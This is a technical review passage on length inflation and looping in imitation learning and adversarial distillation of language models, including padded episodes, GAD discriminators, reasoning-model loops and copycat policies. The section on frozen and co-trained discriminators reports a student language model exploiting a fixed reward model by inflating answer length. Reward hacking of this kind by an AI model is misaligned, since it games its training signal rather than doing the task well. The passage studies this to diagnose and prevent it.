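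The algorithm that learns from preferences gave the oddest results: across 15 seeds on these tasks, some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance. The code compares clips of equal length, which all have the same true score in this problem, so the comparisons contain no information and the learned reward keeps its random initial values. Someone who ran only one lucky seed on one version could therefore have reported success with a method that had learned nothing.

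Some differences between implementations have causes other than how episodes end. DERAIL's other tasks run for a fixed number of steps and test skills such as ignoring noise, finding a long path without a wrong turn and sorting a list. One GAIL implementation did significantly worse than the other two on four of these tasks.

### A trip padded to a fixed length

The argument for fixed lengths looks weakest when the learner also has to copy where to stop, as with TrajGAIL's vehicle trips. A user in the same online thread described such a project, whose episodes could finish well before any limit, and the reply was to pad them to an upper bound.

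In pole-balancing, the episode ends when the pole falls because a designer decided that falling is failure, whereas a trip ends wherever the driver or the policy chooses to end it, even on the wrong street. A learner therefore can't infer from the ending where a good trip stops. The learner also can't solve the task from the sign of the reward alone. On the one-block network, the positive reward made trips far too long and the negative reward made them too short. The maintainers' objection concerns tasks where that one bit of information is enough, so it doesn't apply here.

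Fixed-length episodes still work, provided the policy keeps its action for ending the trip. seals' *Utilities* describes a wrapper, a piece of code around the simulation, that never reports an ending. Once the task is over, the wrapper ignores further actions and keeps returning a fixed observation until the time limit. If the program pads the real trips in the same way, the discriminator scores this observation like any other. The padding is close to DAC's absorbing state, except that it stops at the time limit.

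Suppose every trip on the block is padded to 50 decisions, with the positive reward and γ = 0.95. A real trip, which covers three links, then has two decisions to continue, one to end and 47 padded steps. When the learner's trips average three links too, D is 1/2 for all of them, and ending now or driving one more link first gives the same return. If its trips average six links, ending now is better by 0.39. If they average two, driving on is better by 0.42. Training thus pushes the average towards three links. (These figures extend the block example and assume an ideal discriminator.)

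Dsouza points out that in fixed-length versions, the best action after reaching the goal is unclear. Actions during padding have no effect, but a discriminator that receives them could still use them to tell the learner from the expert. The Google team avoids this by recording a zero action in the absorbing state. A fixed-length version that removed the choice of stopping would be worse, because it would recreate the mismatch in the human door and hammer data.

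Padding also tends to slow training. In the example, nothing happens on 94% of the steps in each padded real trip, and the maintainers acknowledge that variable-length episodes tend to speed up training by cutting out such steps. A fixed length also means dropping or truncating any trip longer than the limit, which matters for data with a few very long trips.

A second wrapper in seals wastes no steps. It hides the end of each episode and starts the next one, joining several episodes into a single long one. On the block, ending a trip then leads to a new trip, so a memoryless learner has the same future whether it continues or ends. Under all three reward formulas, the two choices balance when D is the same for both, which again means an average of three links.

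Hidden restarts can also leak information about where episodes end. In December 2022, PavelCz, a contributor to the project, noted in *Don't override terminal observation when using AutoResetWrapper* that the wrapper replaced the last observation of each episode with the first observation of the next. For the household robot, the arm would appear to jump straight back to the counter after setting down the mug, and a reward model could learn to recognise that jump. PavelCz proposed adding a step with zero reward between episodes. A reviewer replied that zero seemed fine in many cases but that some reward functions can be negative, and the two agreed to let the user choose the value.

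The restart wrapper suits tasks that end in success better than tasks that end in a fall. A walking robot that tips over would restart upright, in a position that every demonstration contains, so falling would become a way to return to states the demonstrations cover.

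## Language models trained against a discriminator that write too much

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops when it produces a special end token. It can go on too long, like a vehicle that never chooses Terminate. Student models trained by one adversarial method write too much, but the explanation from the robot and route cases does not apply to them, because they receive one reward for the whole answer instead of one per step.

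### How generative adversarial distillation works

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. When only the teacher's text is available, the usual method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, which is behavioural cloning under the name SeqKD. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposed generative adversarial distillation (GAD), in which the student also trains on its own answers. The main teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the 200,000 training prompts came from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

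The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a score, s, after the last token of an answer. Unlike D, the score is not a probability and can be any number. After a warm-up on the teacher's answers, training repeats these steps:

1. The student writes eight answers to a prompt, each at most 1,536 tokens long.
2. The discriminator scores all eight, along with the teacher's stored answer.
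3. An algorithm called GRPO subtracts the average of the eight scores from each one and divides by their standard deviation. With four answers scoring 1, 1, 3 and 3, for example, the results would be −1, −1, 1 and 1.
4. The program makes every token of an above-average answer more likely and every token of a below-average answer less likely. A small penalty discourages the student from moving far from a reference model.
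5. The program updates the discriminator to reduce the loss −ln σ(s_teacher − s_student), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss depends only on the difference between the teacher's and student's scores. It is 0.13 when the teacher's answer scores two points higher than the student's and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

### What changes with one score per answer

On the city block, a longer trip collected more positive rewards. In GAD, each answer receives one score, whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000. Adding 5 to every score changes neither the discriminator's loss nor the student's update, since both depend only on differences between scores. The sign of the reward therefore has no effect that a step penalty or an end-state reward could correct. If the reward favors longer answers, it must be because the discriminator gives them higher scores.

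Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved what an ideal discriminator would learn. Its score for an answer is

s = ln(teacher's probability of the answer / student's probability of the answer) + c,

where c depends only on the prompt. This is the log-ratio reward applied to whole answers. It favours long answers only while the student writes them less often than the teacher does.

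Suppose the teacher gives a long answer to some prompt 60% of the time and the student 20% of the time. The long answer then scores ln(0.6/0.2) − ln(0.4/0.8) = 1.79 points more than the short one, and the student learns to write more long answers. If it overshoots to 90%, a retrained discriminator scores the long answer 1.79 points lower. The two scores are equal at 60%, the teacher's own rate. In the three-state problem, retraining could not bring the learner back to the expert, but here it can. A frozen discriminator would keep paying the original 1.79 points however often the student wrote long answers. (The percentages are invented for illustration.)

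### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

Ye and colleagues compared a frozen discriminator with one trained alongside the student. For the frozen version, they fine-tuned a student for one epoch, trained a discriminator on its answers for two more, and then used that discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student had begun to exploit it, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The teacher's answers to the LMSYS test prompts average 329 tokens. They report that training with the co-trained discriminator was stable for thousands of steps and showed no sign of such exploitation.

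This result fits the calculation, but it does not show what the frozen discriminator was rewarding, because a neural network's score has no separate term for length that a researcher could inspect.

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, built a discriminator that receives only eight numbers about each answer: ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions and the length. A logistic formula combines these numbers, their squares and their products into the discriminator's output, D. The reward is ln(D), given once per answer. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstration answers, some for adults and some for children, and each audience had a separate discriminator.

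The frozen discriminator gave length positive weights for both audiences. For adults, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises the discriminator's odds that the expert wrote it about tenfold through the length and squared-length terms alone. The student's average answer length rose by the same amount during training. When the researchers kept refitting the discriminator, the average rose only from 553 to 648 tokens.

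By the end, the frozen discriminator usually scored the student's answers above the expert's. In random pairs of one expert answer and one student answer, the expert's scored higher only about 8% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A judge model picked the student trained with refitting in 84% of direct comparisons, excluding ties.

The best evidence that length caused the damage is that freezing the discriminator did little harm once its length feature was removed. With the feature, the students trained with a frozen discriminator beat the original model in 58.1% of decided comparisons, compared with 85.8% for those trained with a refitted one. Without it, the figures were 83.7% and 84.6%.

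The large increase occurred only when the student had first been fine-tuned on the demonstrations. A student that skipped this stage did not show the increase, even with a frozen discriminator, and the paper does not establish why. With refitting, the output length was still 648 tokens, 22% above the demonstrations' average of 532.

### The September 2026 length figures

In September 2026, Cui, Zhu and colleagues reported "strong length inflation" in standard GAD, whose discriminator is retrained throughout (*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*). The table gives average answer lengths in tokens on the LMSYS test prompts. GRGC is their modified version of GAD.

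| Student | Teacher | Before distillation | SeqKD | GAD | GRGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 329.1 | 338.9 | 318.2 | 438.0 | 328.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 329.1 | 317.8 | 310.4 | 396.1 | 335.7 |

The larger student trained with GAD writes answers 33% longer than the teacher's, and the smaller one writes answers 20% longer. Cui and colleagues probably carried over the larger student's figures from the 2025 paper, so only the smaller student's row adds new evidence about GAD. The larger student's figures for the teacher, the undistilled model, SeqKD and GAD all match that paper's appendix to the decimal place, even though the two teams used different training schedules and different ways of sampling answers.

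The inflation was already visible in 2025. Across the five students that Ye and colleagues trained, GAD's answers to the LMSYS prompts were 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's, while SeqKD's were within about 3%. With GAD, every student also wrote at least 11% more on LMSYS than before distillation. Ye and colleagues write that GAD keeps the original model's length distribution, which is roughly right for two of their other three test sets. They selected the reported checkpoints partly for acceptable answer length, so the published averages may understate how long answers became during training.

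This only partly contradicts the claim of stability. An average of 438 tokens is far below answers of 1,300, and nothing in the 2026 table suggests that a co-trained discriminator lets length grow uncontrollably, so the claim that retraining prevents a collapse still holds. The stronger claim, that there was no sign of exploitation, is hard to defend because all five students exceeded the teacher's length.

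The extra length could still have been useful. GPT-4o scored GAD's answers higher than SeqKD's, and human raters also preferred them. But judge models can favour longer answers, and GRGC's results are some evidence that better answers didn't have to be longer. For the smaller student, where the comparison is most direct, GRGC raised the score from 46.05 to 47.36 while cutting the average length from 396 tokens to 336.

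### Why a co-trained discriminator might still favour length

Cui and colleagues point to a mismatch between GAD's two updates. The discriminator learns to separate the teacher's answer from the student's, but GRPO uses only the differences in score among the student's answers. For a given average student score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. If the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers both score 0, the loss is 0.127. If the student answers score 1 and −1 instead, the loss is 0.181.

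GRPO then magnifies whatever differences remain. Scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.02 produce the same update as scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3. If the discriminator scored longer answers even slightly higher, that difference could determine the update whenever a group was otherwise nearly tied. In GAD's training, about 8.5% of groups had a spread of scores less than 15% of the overall spread.

GRGC adds a penalty that pushes each group's scores towards the spacing of a bell curve. It also enlarges the bigger gaps between scores before the student's update. Neither change uses answer length, so the shorter answers are consistent with noisy comparisons causing the length inflation. But the length table compares only the complete method with GAD, so it cannot show which change shortened the answers or whether near-ties had favoured longer ones.

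In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), GAD improved less than other methods that learn from the student's own answers. This may be because the discriminator too easily recognises answers from a student that is far from its teacher, and so gives little information about which of those answers is better.

Ma and colleagues address forgetting in the discriminator. When trained only on the latest answers, it can lose the ability to detect a fault that the student has stopped showing, and the student can then return to that fault. They fill half of each discriminator batch with stored comparisons from recent steps, while the student still learns only from new answers. In one pair of runs with 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% six times under standard GAD and once with the stored comparisons. Below 50%, the student's answers outscore the teacher's more often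 than not, which also happened in the frozen run by Wiliński and colleagues, but here the drops were brief. Quality also improved by 1 to 2 points on average. The paper doesn't report answer lengths, so it is unclear whether such lapses explain the extra tokens.

### Rewards for every token

If each token were scored, the total reward would again depend on length, as in the earlier cases. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) derives a reward from a fine-tuned model without a discriminator. The simplest version rewards each token with the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, which is never positive. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 50-token answer totals −35 and a 100-token answer totals −69, so this reward has a termination bias toward shorter answers.

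Their remedy subtracts the log-probability under an earlier checkpoint of the same model. On one benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter student trained this way won 60.6% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model, against 49.8% without the subtraction. They say the subtraction cancels the length bias, but it does so only if the two log-probabilities are equal on average. On text that the fine-tuned model itself writes, the average difference is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The corrected reward can therefore still be biased towards length, as Watson and colleagues' unshifted reward was for robots.

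In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) give each token a log-ratio reward from a discriminator and average these rewards over the answer instead of summing them. Averaging removes the direct reward for length, although a student could still raise its average by adding tokens that score well. They also tried a single judgement at the last token, which worked best in seven of nine combinations of model and task. On one set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter student answered 85.8% correctly with the single judgement and 38.4% with a judgement for every token. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the weaker per-token results to the discriminator's errors on individual tokens, not to a bias towards long or short answers.

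### Long answers without a discriminator

Some of GAD's extra length may not come from its discriminator, because related methods without one can also produce overlong answers. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher's token probabilities supply the training signal. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying OPD* that answers can suddenly become much longer and more repetitive during this training, until most of the training data consists of answers cut off at the length limit.

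*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) identifies mismatched end tokens as one major cause of overlong answers. A student that has had only basic training may use a different end token from its teacher. Training then penalizes the student's end token, making it steadily less likely, so answers keep growing. Treating the two tokens as a single stop action during training brought lengths back to the teacher's level. Stopping at either token only during generation did not, because training had still made the student less likely to stop.

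## Reasoning models that loop without any reward for length

A student model that learns only to copy a teacher's text, as in SeqKD, still loops, even though its training never scores its own answers and so cannot reward length. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studies reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These models sometimes repeat a sentence or a calculation until they run out of tokens, and the main cause appears to be imperfect copying.

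### Students that loop more than their teacher

The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A response counted as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 word pieces at least 20 times. Looser definitions wrongly flagged some responses, such as those that legitimately repeated a formula.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks among them. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token. The table shows how often responses looped at temperature zero.

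| Model | Parameters | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| Qwen, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 7 billion | 49% |
| Qwen, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 billion | 4% |

A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop as rarely as the original, so most of the looping in the small OpenThinker3 model must come from errors in the copy. Models also looped more often on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues found a looping rate of 13% on the five problems that a model solved most often and 51% on the five that it solved least often. The Phi-4 models were the exception, as they often found the answer to an easy problem and then endlessly repeated a remark about how they would present it.

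In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks such as long division and logic puzzles, and counted repeated digits and repeated statements separately. Among the Qwen3 models, the share of responses with repeated statements fell from 10.4% at 8 billion parameters to 4.3% at 32 billion, while the share with repeated digits rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. Repeated statements also became rarer with size among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These figures narrow the disagreement with Pipis and colleagues, because the loops they describe are mostly repeated statements. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also found less looping in larger models. Among failed AIME responses at temperature zero, 83% from a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept returning to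 a step already found to be wrong, compared with 52% from a 7-billion-parameter model.

### A hard step next to an easy one

One AIME problem pairs up twelve letters at random and asks for the probability that the alphabetically last pair contains G. The small OpenThinker3 model counted the possible pairings correctly, but then kept restating that the letters in each pair are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response off where the final loop began, then had this student model and its teacher each continue it five times at temperature zero. Only the student's continuations looped, all five of them. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with one of the student's.

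Restating a fact is easy to learn because it is possible almost anywhere in a solution. The step that makes progress differs from problem to problem. Pipis and colleagues formalise the consequence in their Proposition 3.1. Suppose there are n equally common situations, each with its own right step. The teacher takes the right step with probability 1−p and an easy backward step with probability p. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the backward step and q₁ to qₙ for the n candidates. Its average training loss is

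L = −p ln q₀ − ((1−p)/n)(ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ).

This loss is lowest when each step's probability equals its frequency in the training data, so q₀ = p and each candidate has probability (1−p)/n.

If the teacher steps backward with probability p = 0.3 and takes the right step with probability 0.7, it always makes progress at temperature zero. If the student cannot distinguish the right step from four others, it gives each of the five a probability of 0.14, so at temperature zero it steps backward. The same happens with only three candidates, which get about 0.23 each. If the backward step leads to the same situation, the student makes the same choice again.

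The student has learned exactly how often the backward step occurs. It loops because the distribution it learned has an error elsewhere and the program always takes the most likely step. A per-step penalty or a learned end-state reward could not correct this, because the training contains no reward to adjust.

### The star-graph experiment

Pipis and colleagues tested the mechanism on a small route-finding task. A start node leads to a root, which branches into five separate paths of four edges each, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model receives the edges in random order, with random labels, and has to write a walk from start to goal. In the training walks, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

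The only difficult step is at the root, where the model has to work out which path ends at the goal before it takes the first edge. Every other node has one way forward. Earlier research had shown that Transformers, the standard networks behind language models, fail to learn to choose the right path at the root from next-token prediction.

The researchers trained a Transformer with about 85 million parameters on two million walks. At temperature zero it moved back and forth between the start and the root many times. A memoryless student with the probabilities above would do so forever. The Transformer receives its whole walk as input and eventually chose a path, but almost at random, so it reached the goal only about one time in five. (These results come from the October 2026 version of the paper, which corrected an error in how the earlier synthetic models were trained. The main conclusions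 did not change.)

With paths of two edges instead of four, the same network found the goal almost every time. The researchers then trained smaller networks on a version of this easier task. The full 12-layer network never jumped back from the root at temperature zero, while a 2-layer network did so about 10 times per walk and a 1-layer network about 53 times. Because all three trained on the same walks, this is good evidence that looping can come from a student's limited capacity rather than from its demonstrations.

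### Errors that recur and loops that strengthen themselves

Loops also appeared when no step was hard to learn. In another version of the task, the teacher chose among the five paths at random and went back to the start after reaching a wrong end. An ideal student would give each path a probability of 0.2, and tiny errors would decide which path ranked highest. If those errors were independent between visits, the top choice would repeat 20% of the time, but it repeated about 80% of the time, so the model kept taking the same wrong path.

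The researchers stopped the looping by changing the training walks so that a path already tried was less likely than the others, by a margin of 0.1. The student trained on these walks never took a path twice and always reached the goal. The original student had the same record of its walk, but in its training data a path already tried was no less likely than the others.

In a third version, that record made the looping worse. There were ten paths, and the teacher chose the right one with probability 0.5 and four of the wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. Once a walk has returned from one of those wrong paths, the student can recognise that path and learn the teacher's probability for it, 0.125. It still can't distinguish the other nine, so it gives each an equal share of the remaining 0.875, about 0.097. The path that has just failed is therefore the most likely single choice. At temperature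 zero, the student took its most-visited path 16.9 times on average, and only 15% of its walks succeeded.

Repetition can also make further repetition more likely. Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with one that only went back and forth between the start and the root. The probability of jumping back then rose towards 1 as a loop went on. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of loops per walk rose from about 6 to 34.

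A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that this is consistent with perfect prediction. On an ordinary walk, one lap from start to root and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and five laps in a row about 0.0004. That is less than the 0.001 share of looping examples. After five laps, a perfect predictor should therefore expect a sixth. At the next visit to the root, it should put the chance of jumping back at about 0.84, and that chance rises with each further lap.

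Real models show a similar rise in confidence. Duan and colleagues found that uncertainty about the next token drops sharply when a loop begins. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) identified internal features of Qwen models that cause endless repetition. The same features are also active when a model repeats text for good reason, so suppressing them in training could damage ordinary writing.

Even a good model can continue a loop that another model began. On a second AIME problem, QwQ-32B took over from its student at the first contradiction and escaped in all five continuations. When it took over much later, after the student had repeated itself many times, it looped in all five. The mathematics that comes next also differs between the two points, so the repetitive history may not be the only reason for the different outcomes.

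### Why a higher temperature only partly helps

At temperature T, the program chooses each step with probability proportional to its learned probability raised to the power 1/T. If a student gives the backward step a probability of 0.3 and each of five candidates 0.14, the program chooses the backward step 90% of the time at T = 0.2, 48% at T = 0.5 and 30% at T = 1. A higher temperature therefore breaks loops, but it does not help the student identify the right candidate.

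In the star graph, accuracy therefore stayed near one in five at every temperature as long as the training walks never left the correct path. Pipis and colleagues then added exploration. At the root, the teacher took the correct path with probability 0.5, a wrong one with 0.2 and the jump back with 0.3. A student trained on these walks learned to return from a wrong end and try again, and its accuracy rose with temperature from nearly zero. But at high temperature its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with the teacher's 24.6, because it still spread its probability almost evenly over the five paths.

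When the teacher's choice was random, however, a high temperature shortened the student's walks to about the teacher's length. Raising the temperature therefore works reasonably well when small errors decide a tie, but poorly when the student never learned a step. On LoopBench, repeated digits persisted even at a temperature of 1. Duan and colleagues also note that raising the temperature often makes reasoning less accurate.

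Penalising repetition directly can also make outputs worse. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) found that DRY, a rule that lowers the probability of tokens that would extend an earlier repetition, reduced reasoning accuracy by up to 14.2 points. A modified rule that counts repetitions kept the accuracy of ordinary sampling, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs ran to the length limit, but it produced fewer new items in lists. Looping remains a problem at default settings, where two open models looped in 21% and 16% of responses to prompts that asked for structured output.

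### Memory in the policy and memory in the discriminator

Choi and colleagues gave TrajGAIL the whole route so far to stop it from circling. Language models also take their whole history as input but still loop, so access to the past is not enough to prevent loops, even when looping isn't rewarded.

The star-graph results count against adding memory to the policy alone. On the city block, giving a step count only to the policy also failed to shorten trips, though there the cause was the reward. The star-graph results do not refute TrajGAIL's design, because its discriminator also has memory and can give a second lap a lower score. A student that only copies text has no such check, because it trains on the teacher's histories and its own loops never enter the data to be marked as errors.

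### Imitators that repeat their last action

Driving and robotics researchers met a related problem years earlier. An imitator that receives past observations may learn to repeat its previous action instead of responding to the current situation. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named this the copycat problem and illustrated it with a car at a red light. The expert brakes at every time step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts every step of this recording correctly except the one where the light changes, but on the road it would never start moving.

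The copycat problem is a form of causal confusion, in which an imitator mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. It does well on recordings, where the expert has already braked, but fails when it has to start braking itself.

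They also reproduce results from an earlier driving simulation that compared two otherwise identical networks. The one that received the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better but drove little more than half as far. It also averaged 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. Prediction error on recordings is therefore an unreliable test of whether memory helps, much as the discriminator's loss was an unreliable sign of loops on the city block.

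Wen and colleagues measured the copying directly on six simulated robot tasks with the robots' velocities hidden. They trained policies to imitate an expert from the last two observations, then tested how well a separate network could predict each action from the previous nine. The network's error was 3 to 38 times smaller for the imitators' actions than for the expert's. Some policies trained to imitate a running robot never started to move.

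History still helped in five of the six tasks, because two observations reveal velocity and a single one does not. For the two-legged walker, the average score was 363 with one observation and 592 with two, while the expert scored 2,428. Wen and colleagues raised the two-observation score to 1,296 by adding an adversary to the training. This second network is trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy learns features that make this difficult. The adversary also receives the current action, so the policy has no reason to discard information that the previous and current actions share.

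Leaving past actions out of the input isn't enough, because imitators commonly infer them from past observations (*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, 2021). More data may not help either. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), simulated cars trained on more data were more likely to stop and never move again. This is likely because, in the added recordings too, a stationary car usually remains stationary in the next frame.

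### Longer histories for robots

Most robot policies trained by imitation still use no history or only one or two past frames, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) attributes this to causal confusion. But a robot without memory can also get stuck. If it misses a grasp and the scene looks the same as before, it may repeat the failed movement.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, argue that longer histories are less harmful than commonly thought. They trained nearly 200 policies, varying the task, the amount of data and the network. With half the usual data, longer histories lowered success on several tasks, but most of this drop disappeared with more data and a suitable network. In one real-world task, a robot had to move exactly two scoops of marshmallows into a bowl and then press a button. The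 number already in the bowl varied, so the robot had to remember its earlier scoops to know when to stop. A policy with a history of 92 time steps did this reliably after training on 100 demonstrations.

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, are less optimistic and attribute the failures to coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and expert demonstrations include only a few of them. In a test similar to the step counter, a simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit code, and the researchers trained its policy to work out from the history how many buttons it had pressed. The policy's count became more accurate on unseen expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts, accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. A count that the program supplies directly, as in the city block example, avoids this problem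 because it stays correct when the robot leaves the expert's path.

The BPP method replaces the full history with a few key moments, such as each button press, which a separate vision-language model picks out. With BPP, a robot that misses the sugar three times before getting a spoonful into the coffee has the same recorded history as one that succeeds on the first try. In real-world tests, BPP's success rate was 70% higher than the best alternative's.

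Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, still regard causal confusion as a hazard, because each known case has needed its own fix and no fix has been shown to work on another. They mention DAgger as a general remedy, but its expert corrections are expensive. Wen and colleagues' results support this. Their two-legged walker scored 2,170, close to the expert's score, with 1,000 queries to the expert, but only 701 with 100. Adversarial imitation gets part of the same benefit without querying an expert, because its discriminator is also trained on the learner's own loops.
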